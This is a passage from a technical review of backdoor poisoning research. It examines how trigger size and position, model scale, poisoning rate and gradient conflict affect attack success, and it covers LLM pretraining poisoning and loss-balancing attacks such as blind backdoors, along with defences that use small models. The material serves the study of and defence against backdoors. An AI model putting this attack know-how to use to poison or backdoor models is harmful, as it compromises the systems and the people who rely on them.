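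When the experimenters unfroze AlexNet layer by layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it began to learn the backdoor once all three of its fully connected layers could change. These layers contain more than 50 million weights, but AlexNet still didn't reach a high ASR in most settings. *SoK* therefore says that limited capacity isn't the only reason for AlexNet's resistance. It suggests, without testing the idea, that dropout (which randomly switches off values during training) may interfere with the trigger because AlexNet applies it before its fully connected layers, while VGG-19 applies it after them.

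Slightly enlarging the patch often changed the attack success rate (ASR) more than switching networks did. On MNIST, AlexNet's ASR was about 10% with the two smaller patches but as high as 80% with the largest. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, increasing the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet-152's ASR from 40% to more than 90%.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the position of the patch mattered most. A patch in the corner usually had an attack success rate (ASR) of around 0%, although a large green one reached up to 40%. Moving the patch to the middle raised ASR sharply for all four networks. The networks had to separate the same 200 classes in either case, so the failures in the corner can't show that the main task left no capacity for a backdoor.

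The losses in clean accuracy don't fit the limited-capacity explanation either. At a 2% poisoning rate on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-152 lost 2.1 points, from 83.96% to 81.90%. GoogLeNet, which has about a ninth as many weights, lost 0.3 points.

AlexNet's accuracy on this dataset also shows how easily comparing architectures can mislead. It was about 46% with the earlier layers frozen, but only 21.73% after the experimenters retrained the three fully connected layers to make the backdoor more effective. Neither version is a good substitute for a smaller but otherwise similar ResNet.

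### Larger networks can need less poison

The strongest evidence that larger image classifiers are easier to backdoor comes from *Backdoor learning curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Their all-to-all attack added a pattern across the whole image.

| Poisoning rate | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 ASR (%) | ResNet-50 ASR (%) | ResNet-18 clean accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 clean accuracy (%) |
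|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 | 80.7 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 98.3 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 98.9 |

At the lower poisoning rate, ResNet-50's ASR was about 30 points higher. Clean accuracy limits the ASR of an all-to-all attack, but the two networks' clean accuracy differed by only about two points, so ResNet-50 learned the backdoor better from the same poisoned images.

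But ResNet-18 reached 88% with three times as many poisoned images, so it had enough capacity for most of the backdoor. ResNet-50 is also deeper, has a different internal structure and began with different pretrained features, any of which could have helped it learn from fewer examples. The pretraining set included the ten Imagenette classes, so neither network had to learn the main task from scratch.

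Cinà and colleagues also studied a kind of capacity that doesn't depend on the number of weights. They trained simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, to separate two classes. In the notation used earlier, training minimised

$$L_{\text{main}}(\theta)+\beta L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Ω is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Increasing λ regularises the classifier more strongly, which pushes it towards a simpler function. Cinà and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 and measured how quickly the error on triggered test pictures fell, which gives the learning curve in the paper's title.

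With a strong enough penalty, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean pictures but barely learned the backdoor. Larger or more visible triggers worked over a wider range of penalties. The classifiers kept the same number of weights throughout. Poor optimisation can't explain the failures, because standard training reliably finds the best solution for this type of problem.

This is some of the best evidence for a version of the capacity explanation, but it concerns a limit on the size of the weights. Suitable weights may still exist, but the penalty on them can exceed the reduction in training loss they would bring, especially when the trigger is faint, as in the earlier linear example.

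### One image of the target

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, also attributed a difference in attack success to model size. Their attacker plants a "latent" backdoor in a model that other people will later adapt to their own tasks. The trigger produces internal features resembling those of a class that the original model can't yet output. If a victim adapts the model to a task that includes this class, the backdoor activates.

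The attacker needs pictures of the future target class to learn which features to imitate. Yao and colleagues tried the attack with 3 to 50 pictures, depending on the task, and then with only one.

| Task | Layers in the network | Classes in the victim's task | Success with several pictures (%) | Success with one picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5 | 96.6 | 46.6 |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 17 | 100 | 70.1 |
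| Faces | 16 | 65 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Irises | 16 | 520 | 100 | 78.6 |

The success rate fell most for the smallest network. Yao and colleagues believe that larger models have more freedom to adjust their internal features to the trigger. That may be part of the reason, but each task also used different pictures. One handwritten digit may represent its class less well than one photograph represents a face. The face and iris attacks started from the same network, yet their success rates with one picture differed by 14 points.

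The small network reached a 96.6% success rate with more pictures, so it had enough capacity for the backdoor. Competition from the main task is also unlikely to explain its low success rate with one picture, because it had the fewest classes to separate.

Yao and colleagues had to attach the trigger to features fairly late in the network because the optimisation often failed to converge in earlier layers. Those layers can produce many values, about 25,000 in the face network, so in this case more dimensions made the backdoor harder to plant. The researchers thought more data and computing power might solve the problem.

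They also planted backdoors for several politicians in one face-recognition model. Success stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of making the optimisation converge with more triggers. The network has well over 100 million weights, so nine triggers are unlikely to have used up its capacity.

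### When the larger model is harder to attack

Some attacks work less well on larger models. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack after ordinary training, when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits. The attacker plants the backdoor by choosing which way to round. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 87.77% with ResNet-18 to 70.76% with the larger ResNet-34.

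The paper suggests that ResNet's shortcut connections, which let information bypass some layers, weaken the effect of the rounding. Whatever the cause, this attacker can only make small changes to existing weights, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger network could learn from poisoned data.

In *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), the large vision transformer ViT-L-14 was more robust than the smaller ViT-B-32. Each model divides a picture into square tiles, and the number at the end of its name is the width of a tile in pixels. A 22×22 trigger can fit inside one of the smaller model's tiles but has to spread over several of the larger model's. *Backdoor Vectors* suggests that this difference in tile size explains most of the difference in robustness. Comparing the two models only by their number of weights would miss the effect of tile size.

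### Language models from half a billion to 14 billion parameters

Language models come in families with similar designs but very different sizes, which makes the effect of scale easier to study. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Average ASR over three attacks rose from 78.63% with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% with 14 billion. The largest increase for a single attack was from 78.21% to 96.15%.

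*Semantic Consensus Decoding* concludes that larger models have more capacity to memorise backdoor patterns. The trend holds across all three attacks, but the smallest model had already learned most of the backdoor, and a model 28 times as large added only about 16 points. The larger models were also better at writing correct Verilog, and that skill, rather than extra room to store a pattern, may have helped them learn more from each poisoned example.

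A study of pretraining found that model size had much less effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data.

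The experiment doesn't fully isolate model size, because the amount of clean text grew with the models. Larger models might need fewer poisoned examples, but the extra clean text might cancel that advantage. The backdoor was also a single, simple behaviour, which is much less demanding than 200 triggers with 200 different targets.

### Small models as backdoor detectors

Some defences depend on small models learning backdoors easily. *Learning from Distinction* (2024) uses a low-capacity model as a teacher to guide a larger student that trains on poisoned data. The teacher's output helps set each example's weight in the student's training. This reduced ASR to 0.67% on CIFAR-10, 6.14% on GTSRB and 1.42% on a subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

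A small teacher is most useful if it learns the simple link between the trigger and the target class more readily than the main task, because the examples it learns unusually easily are then likely to be poisoned. This could explain the weaker result on GTSRB. Traffic signs are also easy to classify, so a small model might learn both clean and poisoned examples quickly.

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) makes the same assumption explicit for text classifiers. It trains a deliberately limited "trigger-only" model alongside the main one and combines their predictions. When the limited model already predicts the attacker's label from the trigger, training pushes the main model less toward learning that link. After training, the defender uses the main model alone.

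*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a side branch of an image classifier in a similar way, to absorb poisoned examples early in training. It also tests an attacker who optimises the trigger so that the side branch won't learn it. In the attacker's own model, ASR was 99.84% in the main branch and 55.59% in the side branch. But when the defender trained a new model on the poisoned data, its side branch still absorbed the poisoned examples first, and the final ASR was 0.01%, with 94.16% clean accuracy.

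These defences are good evidence that many backdoors are easy to learn, which counts against the idea that a backdoor needs a lot of spare capacity. They don't show whether a small model can learn both a backdoor and a difficult main task, because the small model in such a defence doesn't need to do the main task well. The distillation experiment is more direct evidence, since its students had to learn both. Nobody has used either approach to test one trigger per class on a 200-class dataset.

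### How much storage do 200 triggers need?

A rough calculation shows how little information an any-target attack adds. Naming one of 200 classes takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. A table that gives the target for each of 200 triggers therefore takes

$$200\times\log_2(200)\approx 1{,}529\text{ bits}$$

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 7,000 for every bit in the table. Even if each parameter could store only a hundredth of a bit, the network could hold about 110,000 bits, or 72 times the size of the table. Memorizing the labels of all 100,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images would take about 764,000 bits, or 500 times the size of the table.

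The table leaves out trigger detection, which is the hardest part. If each trigger were a 3×3 patch of black and white pixels, its pattern would take 9 bits and its position in a 64×64 picture about 12, so describing all 200 patches would take around 4,200 bits. That is still very little, but the network also has to find the patches in pictures it has never seen, often after cropping or flipping, and avoid reacting to similar patterns in clean pictures.

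The network also has to carry information about the trigger through all its layers. In ResNet-18, the last layer receives only 512 values for each picture, each averaged over all positions. If the triggers differ mainly in their position, earlier layers have to encode that difference in a form that remains after the averaging. The response to the trigger must also be strong enough to outweigh the evidence for the picture's true class.

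Counting bits therefore can't prove that a network has enough capacity for a particular attack. Memorization capacity would be more relevant, because it concerns the inputs a model can relabel without making mistakes on clean data, but it is hard to calculate for a deep network. Marksman provides direct evidence for ResNet-18, because it trained the model to respond to 200 learned triggers on Tiny-ImageNet with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

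## How do the two tasks compete during training?

The main task and the backdoor task compete when a training step that reduces the error on one increases the error on the other. At a low poisoning rate, this can delay the backdoor until the network has learned most of the main task. But networks often learn a simple backdoor faster than the main task, and an attacker who balances the two losses can plant a backdoor in a 1,000-class model without reducing its accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured the conflict on Tiny-ImageNet, so its role in the failures there is unknown.

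### A conflict in a model with two weights

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two weights, the main loss has the gradient (3, 1) and the backdoor loss has the gradient (−1, 1). Lowering the second weight reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the main loss and increases the backdoor loss.

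The dot product, which multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results, measures the overall conflict. Here it is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, and a negative value means that a step for one task alone sets the other back. At a 1% poisoning rate, training follows the weighted average:

$$0.99\,(3,\,1)+0.01\,(-1,\,1)=(2.96,\,1.00)$$

For a small step size η, each loss falls by about η times the dot product of its own gradient and this average. The table compares the first step with a later one, when the main gradient has shrunk by a factor of 1,000 and the backdoor gradient is unchanged.

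| Stage | Main gradient | Combined gradient | Change in main loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 1) | (2.96, 1.00) | −9.88η | +1.96η |
| Late | (0.003, 0.001) | (−0.00703, 0.01099) | +0.00001η | −0.018η |

At first, the model gets worse at the backdoor task even though the training data includes poisoned images. Later, it learns the task at the same 1% poisoning rate.

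At a 1% poisoning rate, the main gradient has to shrink about 99-fold before the backdoor gradient matches it. At 10%, it has to shrink only ninefold. If 200 triggers shared the 1%, the main gradient would have to shrink about 20,000-fold to match each trigger's gradient, ignoring interactions between triggers. In a real network both gradients also change direction during training, so these figures only illustrate how strongly the poisoning rate matters.

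### Would a harder main task delay the backdoor?

The example suggests how having 200 classes could keep a network from learning a backdoor even when it has plenty of capacity. Learning 200 classes takes longer than learning ten, so the main task's gradient may stay large for longer. By the time it shrinks, training may be over, or the learning rate may be too low for the network to learn the backdoor.

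This hypothesis requires the gradients to conflict, and the evidence for that is mixed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) scored 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. Peinemann and colleagues report that this work identified perpendicular gradients for the two tasks as a key characteristic of backdoors. Perpendicular gradients have a dot product of zero, so the main task neither helps nor hinders the backdoor. If the backdoor gradient in the example were (−1, 3), the backdoor loss would fall by 0.1η at the first step. A low poisoning rate would then slow the backdoor without reversing its progress.

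Two papers on other kinds of model reach different conclusions. *BadCLIP++* (2026), on models that match pictures with captions, proves that the clean and backdoor gradients don't oppose each other if the difference between them is small compared with the margin between classes. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), on speech classifiers, argues that backdoor tasks tend to conflict with the clean task because triggered inputs are hard to distinguish from clean ones.

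The attack in *Pmeta-TLA* removes the part of each backdoor gradient that opposes the main gradient. In the two-weight example, this turns (−1, 1) into (−0.4, 1.2), which is perpendicular to (3, 1). The backdoor update then no longer harms the main task, but the main update can still harm the backdoor.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report gradient alignment or learning order on a poisoned image dataset with 100 or more classes. The closest observation is an older one from Schneider and colleagues, whose ImageNet model learned its 1,000 random patches only after about 70 passes through the data. The hypothesis would predict this delay, but the delay could also have occurred without any conflict between the tasks, because each patch appeared in only eight images.

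### Networks often learn simple backdoors first

On smaller datasets, models usually learn the backdoor first, which is the reverse of the order the hypothesis needs. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster during the first few passes through the training data. For six, including the BadNets patch and the blended trigger, it was almost zero after two passes.

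The three slower attacks were SIG, a feature-collision attack and the latent backdoor. Li and colleagues conclude that loss drops faster for stronger attacks. The feature-collision attack fits this conclusion, since it had the lowest success rate of the nine attacks (88.52%). The other two slower attacks still had success rates above 99%, so a backdoor that is learned slowly isn't necessarily weak.

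The loss on BadNets images also fell more slowly at a poisoning rate of 5% than at 10%, and more slowly still at 1%. At 1%, four dirty-label attacks still had success rates above 97%, but the success rates of two clean-label attacks fell from above 99% at the higher rate to 62.13% and 54.39%.

Their defence relies on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. For the first 20 passes, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. Poisoned images tend to fall below 0.5 anyway. The defender then selects the 1% of images with the lowest loss and, near the end of training, increases the model's error on them to remove the backdoor. The average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.38% to 7.27% on GTSRB.

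The head start doesn't always last, however. After 20 passes without the barrier, only 26% of the lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the figure was 89%, so having more classes didn't erase the head start in this comparison, although the learning rate on GTSRB was also a tenth as high.

Networks learn the backdoor quickly early in training partly because the trigger is the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned image. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* explains that the resulting gradients add up across a batch, while those from varied clean images partly cancel. The paper measures the ratio of the gradient's size in its side branch to that in the main branch. This ratio started near 1 and stayed there for clean images, but for poisoned images it rose within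 the first six passes, reaching more than 1,000 for some clean-label attacks.

### When the main task comes first

Even with ten classes, a network can learn the backdoor more slowly than the clean task. Wu and colleagues noticed that networks learned the BadNets patch slowly in the BackdoorBench runs on CIFAR-10, where the loss on patched images fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones. Li and colleagues' network learned the same kind of attack within two passes through the training data, possibly because they trained their undefended models without data augmentation.

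Reducing the amount of poison can have the same effect. BackdoorBench includes a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 in which Li and colleagues' defence picked out the 500 images with the lowest loss. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. Both runs had the same main task and number of classes.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how often the network classified a training image correctly in one pass and wrongly in the next. When the blended trigger was weak or few images were poisoned, this happened more often with poisoned images than with clean ones. It happened less often with poisoned images when the trigger was strong enough and enough images were poisoned.

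Their gradient measurements help explain why. For each weight, they divided the square of the average gradient by the gradient's variance across images, which shows how consistently the gradients point in one direction. This ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones in every setting, especially early in training. Poisoned images also had larger gradients, but at a 0.1% poisoning rate there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

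That is consistent with the two-weight example, in which the main gradient determines the direction of the step at a 1% weight. However, these measurements compare poisoned images with one another, so they don't show whether the backdoor and main gradients point in opposite directions.

### An attacker who balances the two losses

An attacker who controls the loss can weight each task directly instead of accepting the weights set by the poisoning rate. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes an attack that hides code in the part of a training program that computes the loss. During training, the code copies images and adds the trigger to the copies. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, so they can't find good task weights by trial and error.

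Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to choose the weights automatically. With g_m and g_b for the main and backdoor gradients, MGDA finds the weighted average with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha_m,\,\alpha_b}\ \lVert \alpha_m g_m+\alpha_b g_b\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_m+\alpha_b=1,\quad \alpha_m,\alpha_b\ge 0$$

In the two-weight example, MGDA gives the main loss a weight of 25% and the backdoor loss 75%. The combined gradient is (0, 1), and a small step reduces both losses by η. Any backdoor weight between 50% and 83% would also reduce both losses, but 1% is far outside that range. When the main gradient has shrunk a thousandfold, MGDA cuts the backdoor's weight to about 0.1%, which stops the backdoor from undoing the main task.

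Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method for their ImageNet "hen" backdoor, with a nine-pixel pattern as the trigger. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 90 passes, but the attack code stayed inactive until the main loss fell below 2, after the second cut in the learning rate. The model therefore trained on the backdoor only in roughly the last third of the run. That was enough for backdoor accuracy to reach 99%, with main accuracy unchanged at 65.3%.

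They also fine-tuned a pretrained model for five passes with the attack active throughout. The nine-pixel pattern left main accuracy at 69.1%, while a single-pixel trigger lowered it to 68.9%. Both backdoors again reached 99%.

The conflict can therefore be resolved even when the main task has 1,000 classes. A loss just under 2 is far from zero, so learning the backdoor probably didn't require the main gradient to vanish. But because of the late start, the experiment can't show whether the main task would have delayed the backdoor earlier in training. It also used only one trigger and one target. An attacker who controls only the data can't adjust the weights in this way.

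A second experiment compared MGDA with fixed weights on a task with 100 labels. A small network learned to read two-digit numbers, and two triggers made it return the sum or the product of the digits. These targets depend on the picture's content, which makes the backdoor task harder than always answering "hen".

| Training | Main accuracy (%) | Product trigger (%) | Sum trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
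| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
| Equal fixed weights | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

MGDA did better than equal weights on all three tasks, but the model also learned them with equal weights. The paper's text reports a gain in main accuracy of 3% or more, while its table shows about 1.6 points. Reading clean digits is fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence about a main task as hard as Tiny-ImageNet.

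### A race between features and the trigger

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) works out how long a network takes to learn each task. The paper studies a two-layer network that separates two classes. Each image is made up of patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, and the attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger.

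Each feature appears in about 1/K of the pictures, and the trigger appears in a share ρ of them. Early in training, the approximate learning times are

$$T_{\text{features}}\approx\frac{K}{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_0\,\lVert u\rVert^3},\qquad T_{\text{trigger}}\approx\frac{1}{\rho\,\sigma_0\,\lVert v\rVert^3}$$

where ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the strengths of a feature and the trigger, and σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights. If the trigger is s times as strong as a feature, dividing one time by the other gives

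$$\frac{T_{\text{trigger}}}{T_{\text{features}}}\approx\frac{1-\rho}{\rho K s^3}$$

Each later row of the table changes one factor from the first row. The direction of each change matters more than the exact values, because the theory leaves out constants.

| Number of features, K | Relative trigger strength, s | Poisoning rate, ρ | Trigger time ÷ feature time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
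| 200 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

Adding features helps the network learn the trigger first, the opposite of what the hard-main-task hypothesis predicts. With more features, each one appears in fewer pictures, so the network learns it more slowly. The trigger still appears in every poisoned picture, and the time needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of features. Li and Liu conclude that a weaker trigger can succeed when there are more features.

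The theory doesn't show what happens on Tiny-ImageNet. It covers two classes, so K isn't the number of classes, though a dataset with 200 classes probably has more distinct features than one with ten. It also assumes that the trigger is perpendicular to every feature, which removes most of the conflict between the tasks, and that the network is large enough for both.

Under the formula, one trigger per class would be slow to learn. If m triggers share the poisoned images equally, each takes m times as long to learn as a single trigger that uses all of them. At the same total poisoning rate, each of 200 triggers would therefore take 20 times as long as each of ten. An attack could then fail because training ended too soon, even without interference from the main task.

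### Clean data can help the backdoor

Li and Liu tested the effect of the poisoning rate on MNIST with training sets of different sizes. If clean and poisoned images simply competed, adding clean images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed should have weakened the attack. The success rates went the other way:

| Poisoned digits | 2,000 images in total, ASR (%) | 4,000 images, ASR (%) | 8,000 images, ASR (%) |
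|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 6.95 |
| 160 | 3.03 | 96.30 | 98.88 |

A larger training set normally gives the network more updates per pass, but each update then uses proportionally fewer poisoned digits, so the extra updates don't easily explain the improvement.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a related effect on MNIST. Adding clean digits of the kind the attacker had poisoned made the backdoor depend on the trigger, and also spread it to digits the attacker had not poisoned. But with only 50 poisoned digits, the backdoor rate fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the number of clean digits rose from 5,000 to 9,000. With 9,000 clean digits, a batch of 64 contained fewer than 0.5 poisoned digits on average.

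### How much strength can replace missing poison?

In Li and Liu's formula, a trigger that appears in one-hundredth as many images has to be about 4.6 times as strong for the network to learn it in the same time. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show that the required increase in strength depends on whether the model adapts its internal features during training. For the same reduction in images, the trigger would have to be ten times as strong to reach the same success rate if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times as strong if a feature has adapted to the trigger.

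On MNIST with 1% of one class poisoned, they report that the same trigger succeeded 15% of the time with fixed features and 97% with an adapted feature. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either case. If 200 triggers shared a fixed amount of poison, their rule implies that each would have to be 3.8 times as strong as a lone trigger with adapted features, or 14 times with fixed ones. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the theory covers only one trigger and two classes.

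Stronger triggers can also reduce the harm to the main task. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning and a 2×2 patch in the corner. Clean accuracy rose as they strengthened the patch in the training images. Faintly marked images act like ordinary labelling errors, whereas the network can fit clearly marked ones without changing how it treats clean images.

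The attack success rate, however, rose and then fell, because Flynn and colleagues kept the test trigger at a fixed strength. The network easily fits strongly marked images, which then produce almost no gradient, so training does little to make it sensitive to a fainter patch. In their formula for one type of loss, the decline disappears if the attacker strengthens the test trigger by the same amount as the training trigger.

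In clean-label attacks, the gradient for learning the trigger can vanish for a different reason, because the network can fit correctly labelled images without using the trigger. Wu and colleagues (who studied clean-label components, not the BackdoorBench team) tested such an attack on Tiny-ImageNet by poisoning half the images in one class, or 0.25% of the training set.

With randomly chosen images, the backdoor's success rate was 17.06% for a patch and 27.71% for a blended trigger. Choosing images by their loss raised these rates to 32.22% and 37.63%, and a method that also considered the variety of classes raised them to 38.96% and 43.93%. Choosing by loss changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If the gains came from images that the network found hard to classify, a difficult main task may sometimes help a clean-label backdoor, because the network can predict less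 of the label from the image's own features and more from the trigger.
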